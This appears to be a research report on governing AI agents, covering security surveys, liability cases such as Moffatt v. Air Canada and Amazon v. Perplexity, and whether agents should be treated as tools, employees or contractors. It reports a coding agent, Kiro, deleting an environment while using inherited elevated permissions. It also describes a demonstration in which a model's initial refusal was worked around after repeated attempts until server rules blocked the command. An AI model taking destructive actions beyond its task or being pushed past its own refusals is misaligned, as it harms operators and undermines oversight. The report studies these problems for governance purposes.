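Teleport also reports that 76% of organisations with "over-privileged" AI had an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to the access it needed. These figures seem to include suspected incidents. If 70% of organisations were in the first group and 30% in the second, the overall rate would be about 58%, close to the 59% that Teleport reports for confirmed (35%) and suspected (24%) incidents combined. The match also suggests that Teleport counted AI as over-privileged whenever it had more access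 than a person would.

Excess access probably makes incidents more likely and more serious, but the survey can't show how much of the difference it explains. Organisations that use AI more heavily may give it more access and also have more chances for something to go wrong. A security manager who has just dealt with an incident is also more likely to conclude that the system had too much access.

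### Differences between the surveys

In the Strata survey, agents most commonly logged in with static API keys, passwords and shared service accounts, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). Strata Identity's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026) puts the share relying on static keys at 44%. These keys keep working until someone replaces them.

This is not comparable with the 43% in the Aembit survey that use shared service accounts, because organisations choose an agent's account and its credential separately. An agent can have a dedicated identity and still prove it with a static key, just as a clerk can have a personal account with a password that never changes.

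The two surveys also give different figures for how many organisations use agents. In the Strata survey, 40% had agents in production, meaning in real use and not just in tests. The press release for the Aembit survey gives a figure of 85% only three or four months later. Growth that fast is hard to believe. The 85% also conflicts with another result from the same survey, in which 18% said they used no agents, so at most 82% could have had them in production. The surveys probably differed in whom they reached and what respondents counted as an agent, so small differences between their other results are hard to interpret.

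The surveys show more consistently that many organisations lack basic records of their agents. Only 21% in the Strata survey kept a real-time inventory. In the Token Security survey, 82% had discovered an agent they did not know about in the past year, and only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, according to Cloud Security Alliance (2026). An organisation that does not know an agent exists can't have decided whether to treat it as a tool or an employee, but the agent still has whatever access its creator gave it.

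The Token Security survey also suggests that organisations adjust oversight to the task. In the survey, 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and had people review riskier actions. Another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% used fully autonomous agents. Respondents' main signals for governing agents were the risk of the action (63%) and human authorisation (53%). This fits the finding that individual users base the permissions they grant on the task.

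In the Aembit survey, 53% required human approval or review for high-impact or sensitive actions. A 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that nearly four in ten organisations used human approval for agents' actions and that no safeguard was used by more than 40%, according to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*. The two figures could both be right, because the Aembit question covered only the riskiest actions, where approval is most likely.

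When an agent does something unintended, organisations often hold someone other than its user or account holder responsible. In the Aembit survey, 28% hold the security or IT team responsible, 25% the developers, 18% a business or product owner, and only 6% the person who started the agent. Yet 31% let agents operate under human identities, in which case the log may name a salesperson whom the organisation does not blame.

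### Does any survey connect the category to the access?

The published results of these surveys don't show whether organisations that think of agents as employees give them different access from those that think of them as tools. Teleport's report describes AI's move "from tool to teammate", but it compares incidents with access, industry and confidence, not with how respondents thought of AI.

The Cloud Security Alliance came closest to asking organisations how they categorise agents in its survey *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026). Most respondents counted chatbots, service accounts, and API keys or tokens as "AI identities". The Cloud Security Alliance concludes that organisations largely see AI identities in the same way as older non-human ones. But a key only identifies an agent, so someone can count the key as an AI identity and still think of the agent as a colleague.

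Ferrazzi and Smith cite another survey, a 2025 study by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG, in which 76% of executives saw agentic AI more as a coworker than as a tool. The survey did not cover accounts, and those executives may well work for companies where agents run on shared service accounts. They may not know which accounts the agents use, and the engineers who do know may see the agents differently.

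This makes it risky to infer how people think of an agent from the account it uses. A salesperson who lends an agent their login might think of it as a tool, like a browser that fills in forms, or as an assistant they trust with their password. An engineer might use a shared account because the agent seems like any other program, or because a separate account would take a week to arrange. In the Aembit survey, 27% said that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes four days or more of engineering time. That much work is a strong incentive to reuse an existing account, whatever people think the agent is.

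The Aembit data could answer part of the question without a new survey. Respondents reported which kinds of identity their agents use, whether agents often get too much access, and whether different teams describe agents inconsistently (63% agreed that they do). Baron could publish how opinions about excess access vary with the other two answers. But since many organisations use several kinds of identity, the results would not show which of their agents had too much access.

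A proper cross-tabulation would count agents and compare each one's category with its account, permissions and task. Researchers would separately ask each agent's users, sponsor and administrator how they categorise it. They would get its permissions from the access system rather than from people's memory, and record which ones it had used in the past three months.

The table would then show, among agents with similar tasks, what share of those called "employees" and of those called "tools" had access to more than they used. If the sales agent is allowed to read 10,000 records and reads 600 in three months, it leaves 9,400 unused. It might still need some of these, for example for an annual review, so someone who knows the work would have to check the largest gaps.

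Asking three people about each agent matters because they may disagree. If only the administrator's view predicts the agent's access, a chief executive calling agents "digital colleagues" probably has little effect on permissions. If the users' view predicts how carefully they review the agent's work but not what it can access, how people categorise the agent would matter for oversight but not for access.

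The study would have to be larger than the existing surveys. If 74% of agents called "employees" and 60% of agents called "tools" had excess access, researchers would need about 175 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Dividing 228 agents among five categories and three levels of risk would leave only about 15 in each group. Agents at the same company also tend to have similar permissions because the same people set them up, so 140 digital employees at one bank would provide much less information than 140 at different firms.

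## How does the law treat a tool, an employee and a contractor?

An AI agent cannot own money or be sued, whatever a firm calls it. When an agent causes a loss, a court has to decide which person or company is liable, and judges usually start from existing rules for employees, contractors and products.

### Employers, contractors and products

Under American common law, the rules judges have developed case by case, an employer is liable for harm its employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, or vicarious liability. If a shop's driver carelessly hits a cyclist while delivering a sofa, the shop has to pay. The driver is liable too, but an employer usually has more money and better insurance. The shop probably wouldn't have to pay if the driver had borrowed the van for a weekend trip.

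A firm that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's carelessness. But the firm may have to pay if it chose the contractor carelessly, kept control of the part of the work that went wrong, or hired the contractor to do unusually dangerous work. Some duties also stay with the firm no matter who does the work, such as a shop's duty to keep its premises reasonably safe for customers.

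Product liability covers harm caused by defects in a product's design, manufacture or warnings. An injured person can sue the maker even if they didn't buy the product directly from it. These rules mainly cover injuries and property damage, and rarely cover purely financial losses. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

### Control decides the category

The law distinguishes an employee from a contractor mainly by whether the hiring party has the right to control how the work is done. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, defines an employee as an agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of the work. In this older legal sense, an "agent" is someone who acts on behalf of another, the "principal". A shop that has the right to tell its refund clerk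 how to do the job employs the clerk, even if it never corrects the clerk's work.

The Institute's previous version, from 1958, lists other factors, including who supplies the tools, how long the work lasts and whether the pay is by time or by job. Another is whether the two sides believe they are employer and employee, so a label can affect the classification. But a firm can't turn an employee into a contractor just by writing "contractor" in the agreement.

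A court looks at how much a worker is controlled to decide which category the worker belongs in. The question about AI agents in an office is the reverse, whether an agent's category affects how much it is controlled. Sorting agents by the legal test would make any answer circular, because the category would already depend on control.

The category a firm wants for its human workers can also affect how closely it controls them. A firm that wants to avoid payroll taxes and overtime has a reason not to give its contractors detailed instructions, because a court could treat the instructions as evidence of employment. A firm doesn't owe an AI agent overtime, so it can supervise the agent as closely as it likes and still call it a contractor.

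The test would also be hard to apply to an AI agent. A shop writes its agent's instructions, decides what it can access and can switch it off, which resembles employment. But an outside vendor may have trained the model and may update it overnight, and neither company can predict exactly how the agent will answer a customer.

### A wrong refund promise

Suppose a customer buys a $600 sofa in a sale. The shop doesn't give refunds on sale items, but its AI agent tells her by email that she can return the sofa for a full refund. She pays $90 to send it back, but the shop refuses to refund her.

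If a human clerk had sent the email, the main issue would be whether the clerk had authority to make the promise. A firm can be bound by someone with "apparent authority", meaning that the firm's own conduct gives a customer good reason to think that person speaks for it. A clerk at the refunds desk has apparent authority even if the manager has privately banned refunds on sale items, and so does an outside call centre that answers in the shop's name. The contractor rule therefore protects the shop much less from a contractor's wrong promise than from a contractor's careless driving.

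How much the customer could recover depends on when she asked. If she had asked before buying the sofa, the promise might have been part of the bargain, and she could claim the $600. Because she asked afterward and gave nothing in return for the promise, a court might not enforce it. She could still argue that the shop carelessly misled her, but she might recover only the $90.

| A court treats the agent like | Main question | Who would probably pay the customer |
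|---|---|---|
| An employee | Was the promise part of the job the shop gave the agent? | The shop |
| A contractor | Did the shop let the agent speak in its name? | The shop, if it did |
| A defective product | Did a defect cause an injury or damage property? | Probably nobody, because she lost only money |
| A tool the shop uses | Was the shop careless about what it told her? | The shop, if it was |

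The shop might then try to recover its loss from the vendor. Whether it succeeds would depend on their contract, which may limit what the vendor has to pay.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A similar dispute came before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022 after a grandmother's death, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking. Employees later told Moffatt that the airline didn't allow this. Moffatt claimed 880 Canadian dollars, the difference between the two fares.

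Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. According to Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The well-known phrase "separate legal entity" comes from the tribunal's interpretation of the defence.

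The tribunal rejected the defence in February 2024, finding that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" (quoted in Foster & Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*). According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information through the chatbot, and that Moffatt relied on the information and lost money. The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

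Calling the chatbot an employee would probably not have helped Air Canada, because employers are normally liable for what their staff carelessly tell customers. To avoid liability, the airline would have needed the chatbot to count as something like an independent business. Even then, it might have been liable because it had put the chatbot on its own website.

The decision is persuasive but does not bind other courts. Neither side seems to have presented evidence about who designed the chatbot, so the tribunal had little reason to consider whether a software supplier should share the blame.

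### California's ban on blaming autonomy

California has since barred a similar defence. Under Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The governor signed the bill in October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts gives its effective date as January 1, 2026.

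The definition in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers systems that vary in their "level of autonomy", so a firm can't avoid the law by describing its software as an independent colleague instead of a simple tool.

Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether other people or companies were at fault. The sofa shop could argue that the customer had decided to return the sofa before she read the email, or that a faulty update from the vendor caused the mistake, but it could not argue that its agent made the promise on its own.

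AB 316 removes the excuse that the AI acted autonomously, but it doesn't create a new right to sue. The customer would still have to prove that the shop was careless or broke a contract, so Baker Botts goes a little too far in writing that accountability shifts to those who built, modified or deployed the AI. It is also unclear which arguments the ban covers. The law lets a shop argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent's answer, but the answer may have been unforeseeable because the agent acted autonomously.

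### Workday as an employer's agent

The supplier of an AI system can also be liable in its own right. Workday sells software that companies use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday for discrimination, although none of the jobs were at Workday.

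Federal discrimination laws define an "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that these laws did not cover it because it was only a software vendor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed and let the main claims go ahead. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that a supplier can be an employer's agent if the employer has handed it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants. The "agent" in this ruling is the company, not its software.

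Lin contrasted Workday's software, which allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others, with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorted applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removed everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet would not help decide whom to hire. The same is true of the email service that delivers a rejection. Lin found nothing in the laws that distinguishes between delegating the work of screening candidates to a person and delegating it to software.

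At the hearing, Lin raised the case of a vendor that secretly designs its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it do not know this, so they have not discriminated on purpose. Unless the vendor counts as an agent, it seems nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Workday cited an earlier ruling that individual supervisors are not personally liable under these laws. Lin replied that employers control their supervisors closely, so suing the employer is enough, whereas Mobley had not alleged that Workday's customers controlled its software that closely. In this case, the customer having less control was a reason to hold the supplier liable as well.

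The 2024 order decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and his argument that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she let the age-discrimination claims proceed on behalf of a group that may include millions of applicants, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

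On June 22, 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. One reason was that Workday did not dispute that it had designed, maintained and "controlled" the tools from its California headquarters, according to the trade publication HR Dive. In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on a point of age-discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

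### Whose permission does a shopping agent need?

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is a dispute about access. Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. The user has given the agent permission, but Amazon has not. This conflict rarely arises when a firm gives an agent access to its own customer database, because the firm controls both the agent and the database.

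The Assistant in Comet, Perplexity's browser, sends screenshots of the user's browser window to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store. Perplexity chose not to have the browser disclose when an AI agent was active. That disclosure would have let Amazon block the agent. On October 31, 2025, a lawyer for Amazon sent Perplexity a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), accusing it of using agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites.

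Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity had accessed its computers without authorisation. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Perplexity accused Amazon of trying to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling. In March 2026, a federal judge found strong evidence that the Assistant entered accounts with the user's permission but not Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to keep it out of the store while the case continued.

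On appeal, Perplexity argued that its computers never contacted Amazon's. It said the user's browser did that, much as Apple's Safari does when it fills in a shopper's address at the checkout, and that any intention behind a purchase was the user's. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers were directing the Assistant, and that this went well beyond what an ordinary browser does. It also cited as evidence Perplexity's own statement that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper".

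On August 4, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with Perplexity and cancelled the order. Smith (2026) wrote in the opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, that the hacking law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

As in employment law, the result depends on control as well as the name. Even if the Assistant was called a tool, the court still had to decide who was using it, and on the evidence before the panel, that was the user. Smith left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself would be entering Amazon's computers.

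The panel also noted that the hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve real doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, its customers might be guilty of helping. Smith stressed that the ruling was narrow. It does not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for the Assistant's actions, and it does not stop Amazon from restricting access through its terms of service.

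Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on September 21 and accused the company of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether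 to take part.

The pop-up that Muse's users saw refers to Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed". If a shopping agent's user is the one who accesses the site, that user may also be the one who breaks its terms. Treating the agent as a tool protected Perplexity from a hacking claim, but it could leave more of the responsibility with the user.

### Proposals based on employment and agency

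Some legal scholars would apply the rules for human agents to AI more directly. In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) proposes an analogy with *respondeat superior* that treats the AI as the employee and the people or companies behind it as the employer. Those people or companies would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm the AI caused even if they had been careful.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) note that liability sometimes depends on what a person intended, and that AI programs do not have intentions as people do. A company might therefore escape liability by using software to do something a human would be liable for. Ayres and Balkin propose judging the software's behaviour by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and holding the people who design, deploy and use it responsible.

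The liability standard affects whether a business has a legal reason to check its agent's work. Suppose the sofa shop's agent makes 10 wrong promises a month, each costing a customer $200. A $1,000 monthly check would prevent nine of them, saving $1,800. A strictly liable shop would buy the check because it costs less than the losses it would otherwise have to pay for. A shop liable only for carelessness would buy it too, since a court could find it careless to skip a check that costs less than the losses it prevents. A shop that never has to pay would have no legal reason to buy it.

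If the check cost $2,500, the shop would have no financial reason to buy it under either kind of liability. Under strict liability, the shop would pay for the $2,000 of mistakes, while under a standard of reasonable care, the customers would bear the loss. Strict liability would also give the shop a reason to use the agent less if the agent's mistakes cost more than it saved.

Reasonable care has no obvious meaning for software. Suppose the agent makes 10 wrong promises in 10,000 messages, and human clerks would have made 30. The shop could lose all 10 cases if the court asks whether a reasonable clerk would have made each promise. If the court asks instead whether the system is reasonably accurate overall, the shop could win them all, and customers who suffered a loss would get nothing.

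People often object to the employee analogy because an AI cannot pay damages, be punished or lose its job as a person can. The objection about payment is weak against Lior's proposal, because the employer would pay, as it usually does for human staff. It is much stronger against any scheme that makes an AI responsible for itself. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers could assign part of the accountability to an AI, but a court could not collect damages for that part from the software.

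Punishment and dismissal matter because they influence people when nobody is watching. A refund clerk who fears losing the job has a reason to check the policy before making a promise. The shop can switch off an AI agent, but that prospect may not make the agent more careful, and other shops may be running the same model with the same fault.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law mainly to identify problems that arise when an agent acts for a principal. The agent may know things that the principal doesn't, use its discretion badly or serve someone else's interests. Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly for AI agents that make hard-to-interpret decisions and act very fast and at great scale. A clerk who misunderstands the refund policy might mislead 20 customers before a colleague notices, while an AI agent could mislead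 thousands overnight. Kolt calls for new technical and legal systems to make agents' activities more visible and to assign liability for them.

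## Which category should an organisation use?

Professors, consultants, lawyers and software companies give advice on what to call an AI agent, and most list controls to go with the name they prefer. The dispute goes back to at least 1997, when Shneiderman and Maes debated in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* whether people should operate software themselves or delegate work to it.

### A photograph out of focus

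Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, favoured "direct manipulation", in which people point at things on a screen, see the result at once and can undo it. One of his examples showed about 1,500 films as dots on a chart, with sliders to remove the ones that were too long or too old. He thought people who could predict what a program would do would also take responsibility for the result. He disliked words such as "agent", "smart" and "intelligent" partly because they misled designers into leaving important things out of the interface.

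Pattie Maes, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built software agents that learned a person's preferences and acted without waiting for instructions. She argued that computers were becoming too complicated, and their users too inexperienced, for people to do everything by hand. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she would still tell a mechanic what she wanted and leave the details to them. Her group's Kasbah agents traded second-hand goods in much the same way. A seller could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9 and finish within two months.

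Maes's mechanic is a contractor. The seller's instructions to Kasbah would also suit a contractor, because they set a task, a limit and a deadline.

The two speakers agreed on a good deal. Maes said that agents still needed good interfaces and that users should be able to understand and bypass them. Shneiderman accepted that software could adapt in the background if its interface stayed predictable. Maes also agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, just as they should for other software. But she expected agents to make mistakes, so she had deliberately worked on tasks where mistakes would do little harm, such as suggesting a web page. Her argument for delegation therefore doesn't extend easily to paying invoices.

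Shneiderman later recalled that a colleague had borrowed his autofocus camera to photograph one of the debates. Almost all the pictures were useless because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining the camera and thought the photographer and the manufacturer might each deserve some too, but he did not blame the camera.

### A tool with a named owner

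Wiles told Dunham that people who find a mistake in a spreadsheet think of the mistake as their own, but if they call the spreadsheet Steve, they may come to believe that Steve made it. According to Krass, one manager told the researchers that colleagues talked this way about an agent named Kevin.

Wiles advises firms to make one person the owner of each agent and hold that person responsible for its mistakes. Wiles and colleagues add that firms should set standards for review, so that managers cannot ask for another reviewer instead of making an effort themselves. They don't insist that firms call agents tools, and they offer this advice to firms that want to call them employees.

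O'Donnell goes further and calls the "employee" label a branding exercise. He quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who thinks companies should design agents to improve what people can do instead of marketing them as replacements. Like Shneiderman, Acemoglu is concerned with design as well as user behaviour. A firm trying to replace a clerk might build an agent that gives only a recommendation, while a firm trying to help a clerk might build one that shows the invoice and the purchase order side by side.

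Three of the four researchers behind the experiment with managers work at the research institute of BCG, a consulting firm that advises companies on adopting AI. Kropp and colleagues say the challenge is how to adopt agents, not whether to. They therefore have no obvious interest in making agents look bad, although a consultancy can also sell advice on redesigning accountability.

The experiment tested the label but did not test naming an owner as a remedy. An owner who expects to be blamed for errors has more reason to check the work, but no more time to do it. If one manager owns ten agents that each draft 200 invoices a week, spending five minutes on each invoice would take about 167 hours a week. A useful review standard would have to specify which invoices the owner must read, such as those above $5,000, those with new bank details and a random sample of the rest.

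A tool that borrows its user's login can also have too much access. A column in SC Media, a security publication, describes an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. An engineer with elevated permissions deployed Kiro, the company's coding agent, which inherited those permissions. Kiro was supposed to fix a minor bug, but it deleted the environment to rebuild it, and 13 hours of downtime followed. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls.

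Supporters of "tool" can reply that calling an agent a tool doesn't mean it has to use the engineer's login. An administrator can give the agent its own account, and the firm can still name the engineer as the person accountable for it. A separate account would make the log clearer, but it would have prevented the outage only if its permissions had been narrower than the engineer's.

### Job descriptions and probation

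The best argument for calling an agent an employee is that firms have already decided what their employees may do. *To Scale AI Agents Successfully, Think of Them Like Team Members* (Telang, Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a customer-service worker who may refund up to $500. The firm's system blocks anything larger and sends it for approval. An agent on a shared service account may face no such limit and could issue a $5,000 credit in one step. Someone who compares the agent with the worker should notice the missing limit.

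Telang and colleagues would give each agent its own identity, a role and the same limits as a person in that role. They would increase its authority gradually, along an "autonomy ladder". The agent would first draft text, then answer questions from approved internal documents, then propose actions for a person to confirm. It would act alone, within narrow limits, only after these controls had worked. They say many successful deployments stay on the lower rungs.

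Scott's *Deploying Agents Without Onboarding Them Is A Critical Mistake* takes the comparison further, recommending that the agent have a written job description, a human manager and a probation period. Before dealing with real customers, the agent runs in "shadow mode", drafting unsent replies that staff compare with a person's. A person then approves everything it does for its first 30 days of live work, after which a manager checks a sample. i4cp's *Onboard an AI Agent Like an Intern* uses a more junior title but gives similar advice, with the agent starting with limited access and a human owner.

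In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Harvard professor Fuller (2026) argues that defined roles help leaders decide which work to give to people and which to machines. Fuller also expects employees to accept agents more readily when companies present them as solutions to particular frustrations at work. A job description might well have that effect even if the title "employee" does not. In the experiment with managers, the "employee" label did not make people keener to adopt AI, although most were already keen.

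Some supporters have a commercial interest. Raja Iqbal founded a company that sells a platform for AI agents, and Scott writes for Workday, whose human resources software would have more to manage if agents counted as staff. Dern quotes Jensen Huang predicting that companies will onboard agents just as they onboard employees. Huang heads Nvidia, which sells the chips that many agents run on.

Probation is weaker evidence about an agent than it seems. Suppose the invoice agent makes no mistakes in its first 300 invoices. Its true error rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), which would mean 100 mistakes in the next 10,000. Telang and colleagues also warn that an agent that passes a test today may behave differently after its model is updated. A firm would need to repeat at least part of the probation after each update, which it wouldn't do for a clerk.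 Correcting an agent's draft email does not by itself change the model, though Scott says that people who correct an agent's drafts are training it.

Critics of the "employee" label worry that managers will let software take the blame. Ferrazzi and Smith reply that firms should keep calling agents teammates but take the term more seriously, with clear standards, challenge and a human owner. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that formally assigning a supervisor is enough. The managers read that the AI employee reported directly to them, yet those at firms with agents on their organisation charts still seem to have checked its work less well. But nobody told the managers that they would personally answer for its mistakes, so Ferrazzi and Smith's proposal remains untested.

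The label "employee" can also mislead people about access. Williams, in *Your AI has your keys*, reports that some clients who want to "treat AI like an employee" mean giving it a login and the same permissions as the person directing it. An agent that prepares invoices for a finance director would then have the director's access. Scott uses the same comparison to argue for limited access, with a digital badge that opens only a few doors. The label therefore doesn't determine how much access an agent should get unless people also specify what kind of employee they mean.

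### Finished work and an end date

PECB's *The Insider You Never Hired* recommends thinking of an agent as a temporary contractor with privileged access. PECB, which trains and certifies security professionals, would have firms list every agent, justify each permission and let permissions expire. A person would approve any action that involves money, customer data, security policy or communication with outsiders. Each agent would also have a "kill switch", a procedure for stopping its tasks and cancelling its credentials within 60 seconds, and staff would test it every quarter.

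The case for "contractor" is strongest when the work has an end. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (Spinellis, 2026) compares AI agents with both human delegation and outsourcing. Spinellis, a software engineering professor, thinks much of the resistance to delegating work to agents resembles a moral panic. He recommends giving agents tasks that are limited, visible and reversible, with objective ways to check the results. He doesn't say that firms should call agents contractors, but a good contract for a piece of work includes most of the same conditions.

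Both of his historical cases are about poor control. At Barings Bank, the trader Nick Leeson ran both the trading and the back office that recorded it, and nobody was clearly responsible for supervising him. He hid his losses until they destroyed the bank in 1995. Leeson was an employee with a place in the hierarchy, but that did not provide the missing check. A firm could repeat the mistake by letting its invoice agent both prepare payments and reconcile them with the bank statement.

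Boeing outsourced large sections of its 787 aircraft to suppliers around the world and expected them to deliver completed assemblies. The programme ran nearly three years late and billions of dollars over budget, and Boeing found it harder to see problems and fix them at their source. Spinellis concludes that an organisation should keep enough expertise to specify outsourced work, judge it and replace the supplier. If an accounts department used an AI agent to process invoices and dismissed everyone who understood them, nobody there could judge whether the agent had processed them correctly.

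A contractor's client can also refuse to accept finished work. Suppose the invoice agent clears a backlog of 4,000 invoices, and the firm requires 99% of them to be right. Before paying any, the sponsor checks 300 at random and accepts the batch if no more than five are wrong. A batch that meets the standard will pass more than nine times in ten, while one with 3% of its invoices wrong will pass only about one time in ten. Because the sponsor checks only 7.5% of the invoices, the sample could easily miss a single fraudulent one. This works less well for invoices that arrive every day and need paying within a week, because the firm would have to check many small batches and the sponsor might start renewing the agent's access out of habit.

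An AI agent can't lose clients or be sued for bad work as a human contractor can, but the company that supplies it can. In *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown proposes borrowing terms from business process outsourcing, in which a supplier runs part of a client's operations. An ordinary software subscription promises access to a platform, perhaps with guaranteed uptime of 99.99%. An outsourcing-style contract would define the agent's tasks, state what it may and may not do, and set targets for the results, such as processing 99% of invoices correctly. The customer could inspect the agent's decision logs, and the supplier would cover some claims from third parties if the agent exceeded its authority.

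Mayer Brown would earn fees for negotiating such contracts, but it advises both buyers and sellers and describes what each might want. The supplier might refuse to cover harm caused by the customer's bad data, or by an action that a person approved after the agent referred it to them. A manager approves every payment the invoice agent handles, so a supplier could argue that this second exception covers nearly every wrong payment. The customer would then have to pay for any mistakes the manager missed.

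The reply also depends on a supplier having real control over the work. Mayer Brown distinguishes finished agents, which the customer can hardly change, from general-purpose products that customers use to build their own. A firm that writes its own agent's instructions and chooses its data would find it hard to hold anyone else legally responsible for the results, though calling the agent a contractor can still give the firm a good reason to set an end date.

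### Neither a person nor a service account

Specialists in computer identity often argue that agents need their own category. A service account runs fixed code, while an agent can take instructions from whatever it reads, including an attacker's email. Okta adds that an agent often works for a particular person, whose identity is not recorded in a service account's log. Okta proposes recording the human and the agent as a pair.

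Okta built a demonstration in which a security analyst asks an agent to investigate a server. The analyst logs in with a second factor, and the agent exchanges that login for a token that names both the analyst and the agent. The agent then receives a certificate that works for one session, and a temporary account on the server disappears when the session ends. Connecting the agent to the server took 37 seconds.

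During testing, the agent's language model refused to open the file that stores the server's passwords. After several attempts, it agreed to examine a program's memory, which sounds like a reasonable step for an investigator, but the server's own rules blocked the command. Okta ran the demonstration in its own lab with its own products. Even so, the design has a clear advantage, because the rules apply whatever the model concludes and whatever anyone calls the agent.

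In *The Agent Access Model*, written for the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock argues that existing security is designed for a person working at a device at human speed, while an agent may exist only for one task or move data far faster than a person could. PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* recommends treating agents as "workforce counterparts" but not as employees, and giving each one a verified identity, a defined role and permissions for specific tasks.

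Okta and Cloudflare sell security products, so a new kind of account gives them something new to sell. Yet Okta says that agents don't require new tools, and that the methods firms use for powerful human accounts, such as session recording and temporary access, are enough. It argues that these methods work best when one company provides both the login system and the access controls, as Okta does. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026), a summary of its survey with the security company Aembit, tells firms to stop treating agents like extensions of users or service accounts, but similarly says that the principles for controlling them are not new.

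Some engineers would do without the new category. A draft circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF (2026), explains how agents can use existing standards for identifying programs and delegating access. According to TechStackups, the draft proposes no new protocols and treats an agent as a workload rather than a user. Yet its approach also records the user the agent acts for, so it captures much the same information as Okta's pair.

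Whether the old categories suffice may depend on how a firm runs its agents. DataRobot's *What a first-class agent identity actually is* says that an agent's identity is the same as a workload's under certain conditions, such as when each agent corresponds to exactly one workload and there is a reliable register of agents. If one program runs only the invoice agent, the program's identity is enough. If it also runs an agent for staff expenses, the log needs an additional identifier to show which agent changed a record, though this doesn't necessarily require another product.

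### Similar controls under different names

Much of the practical advice overlaps. The table sets out what supporters of each category recommend.

| Source and category | Owner | Separate identity | Least privilege | Review | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues (tool) | One person answers for each agent | No specific advice | No specific advice | Standards that stop managers from just passing the work on | No specific advice |
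| Telang and colleagues (employee) | A clear owner inside the firm | Yes | The limits of the job | A person confirms actions until the controls have proved reliable | No specific advice |
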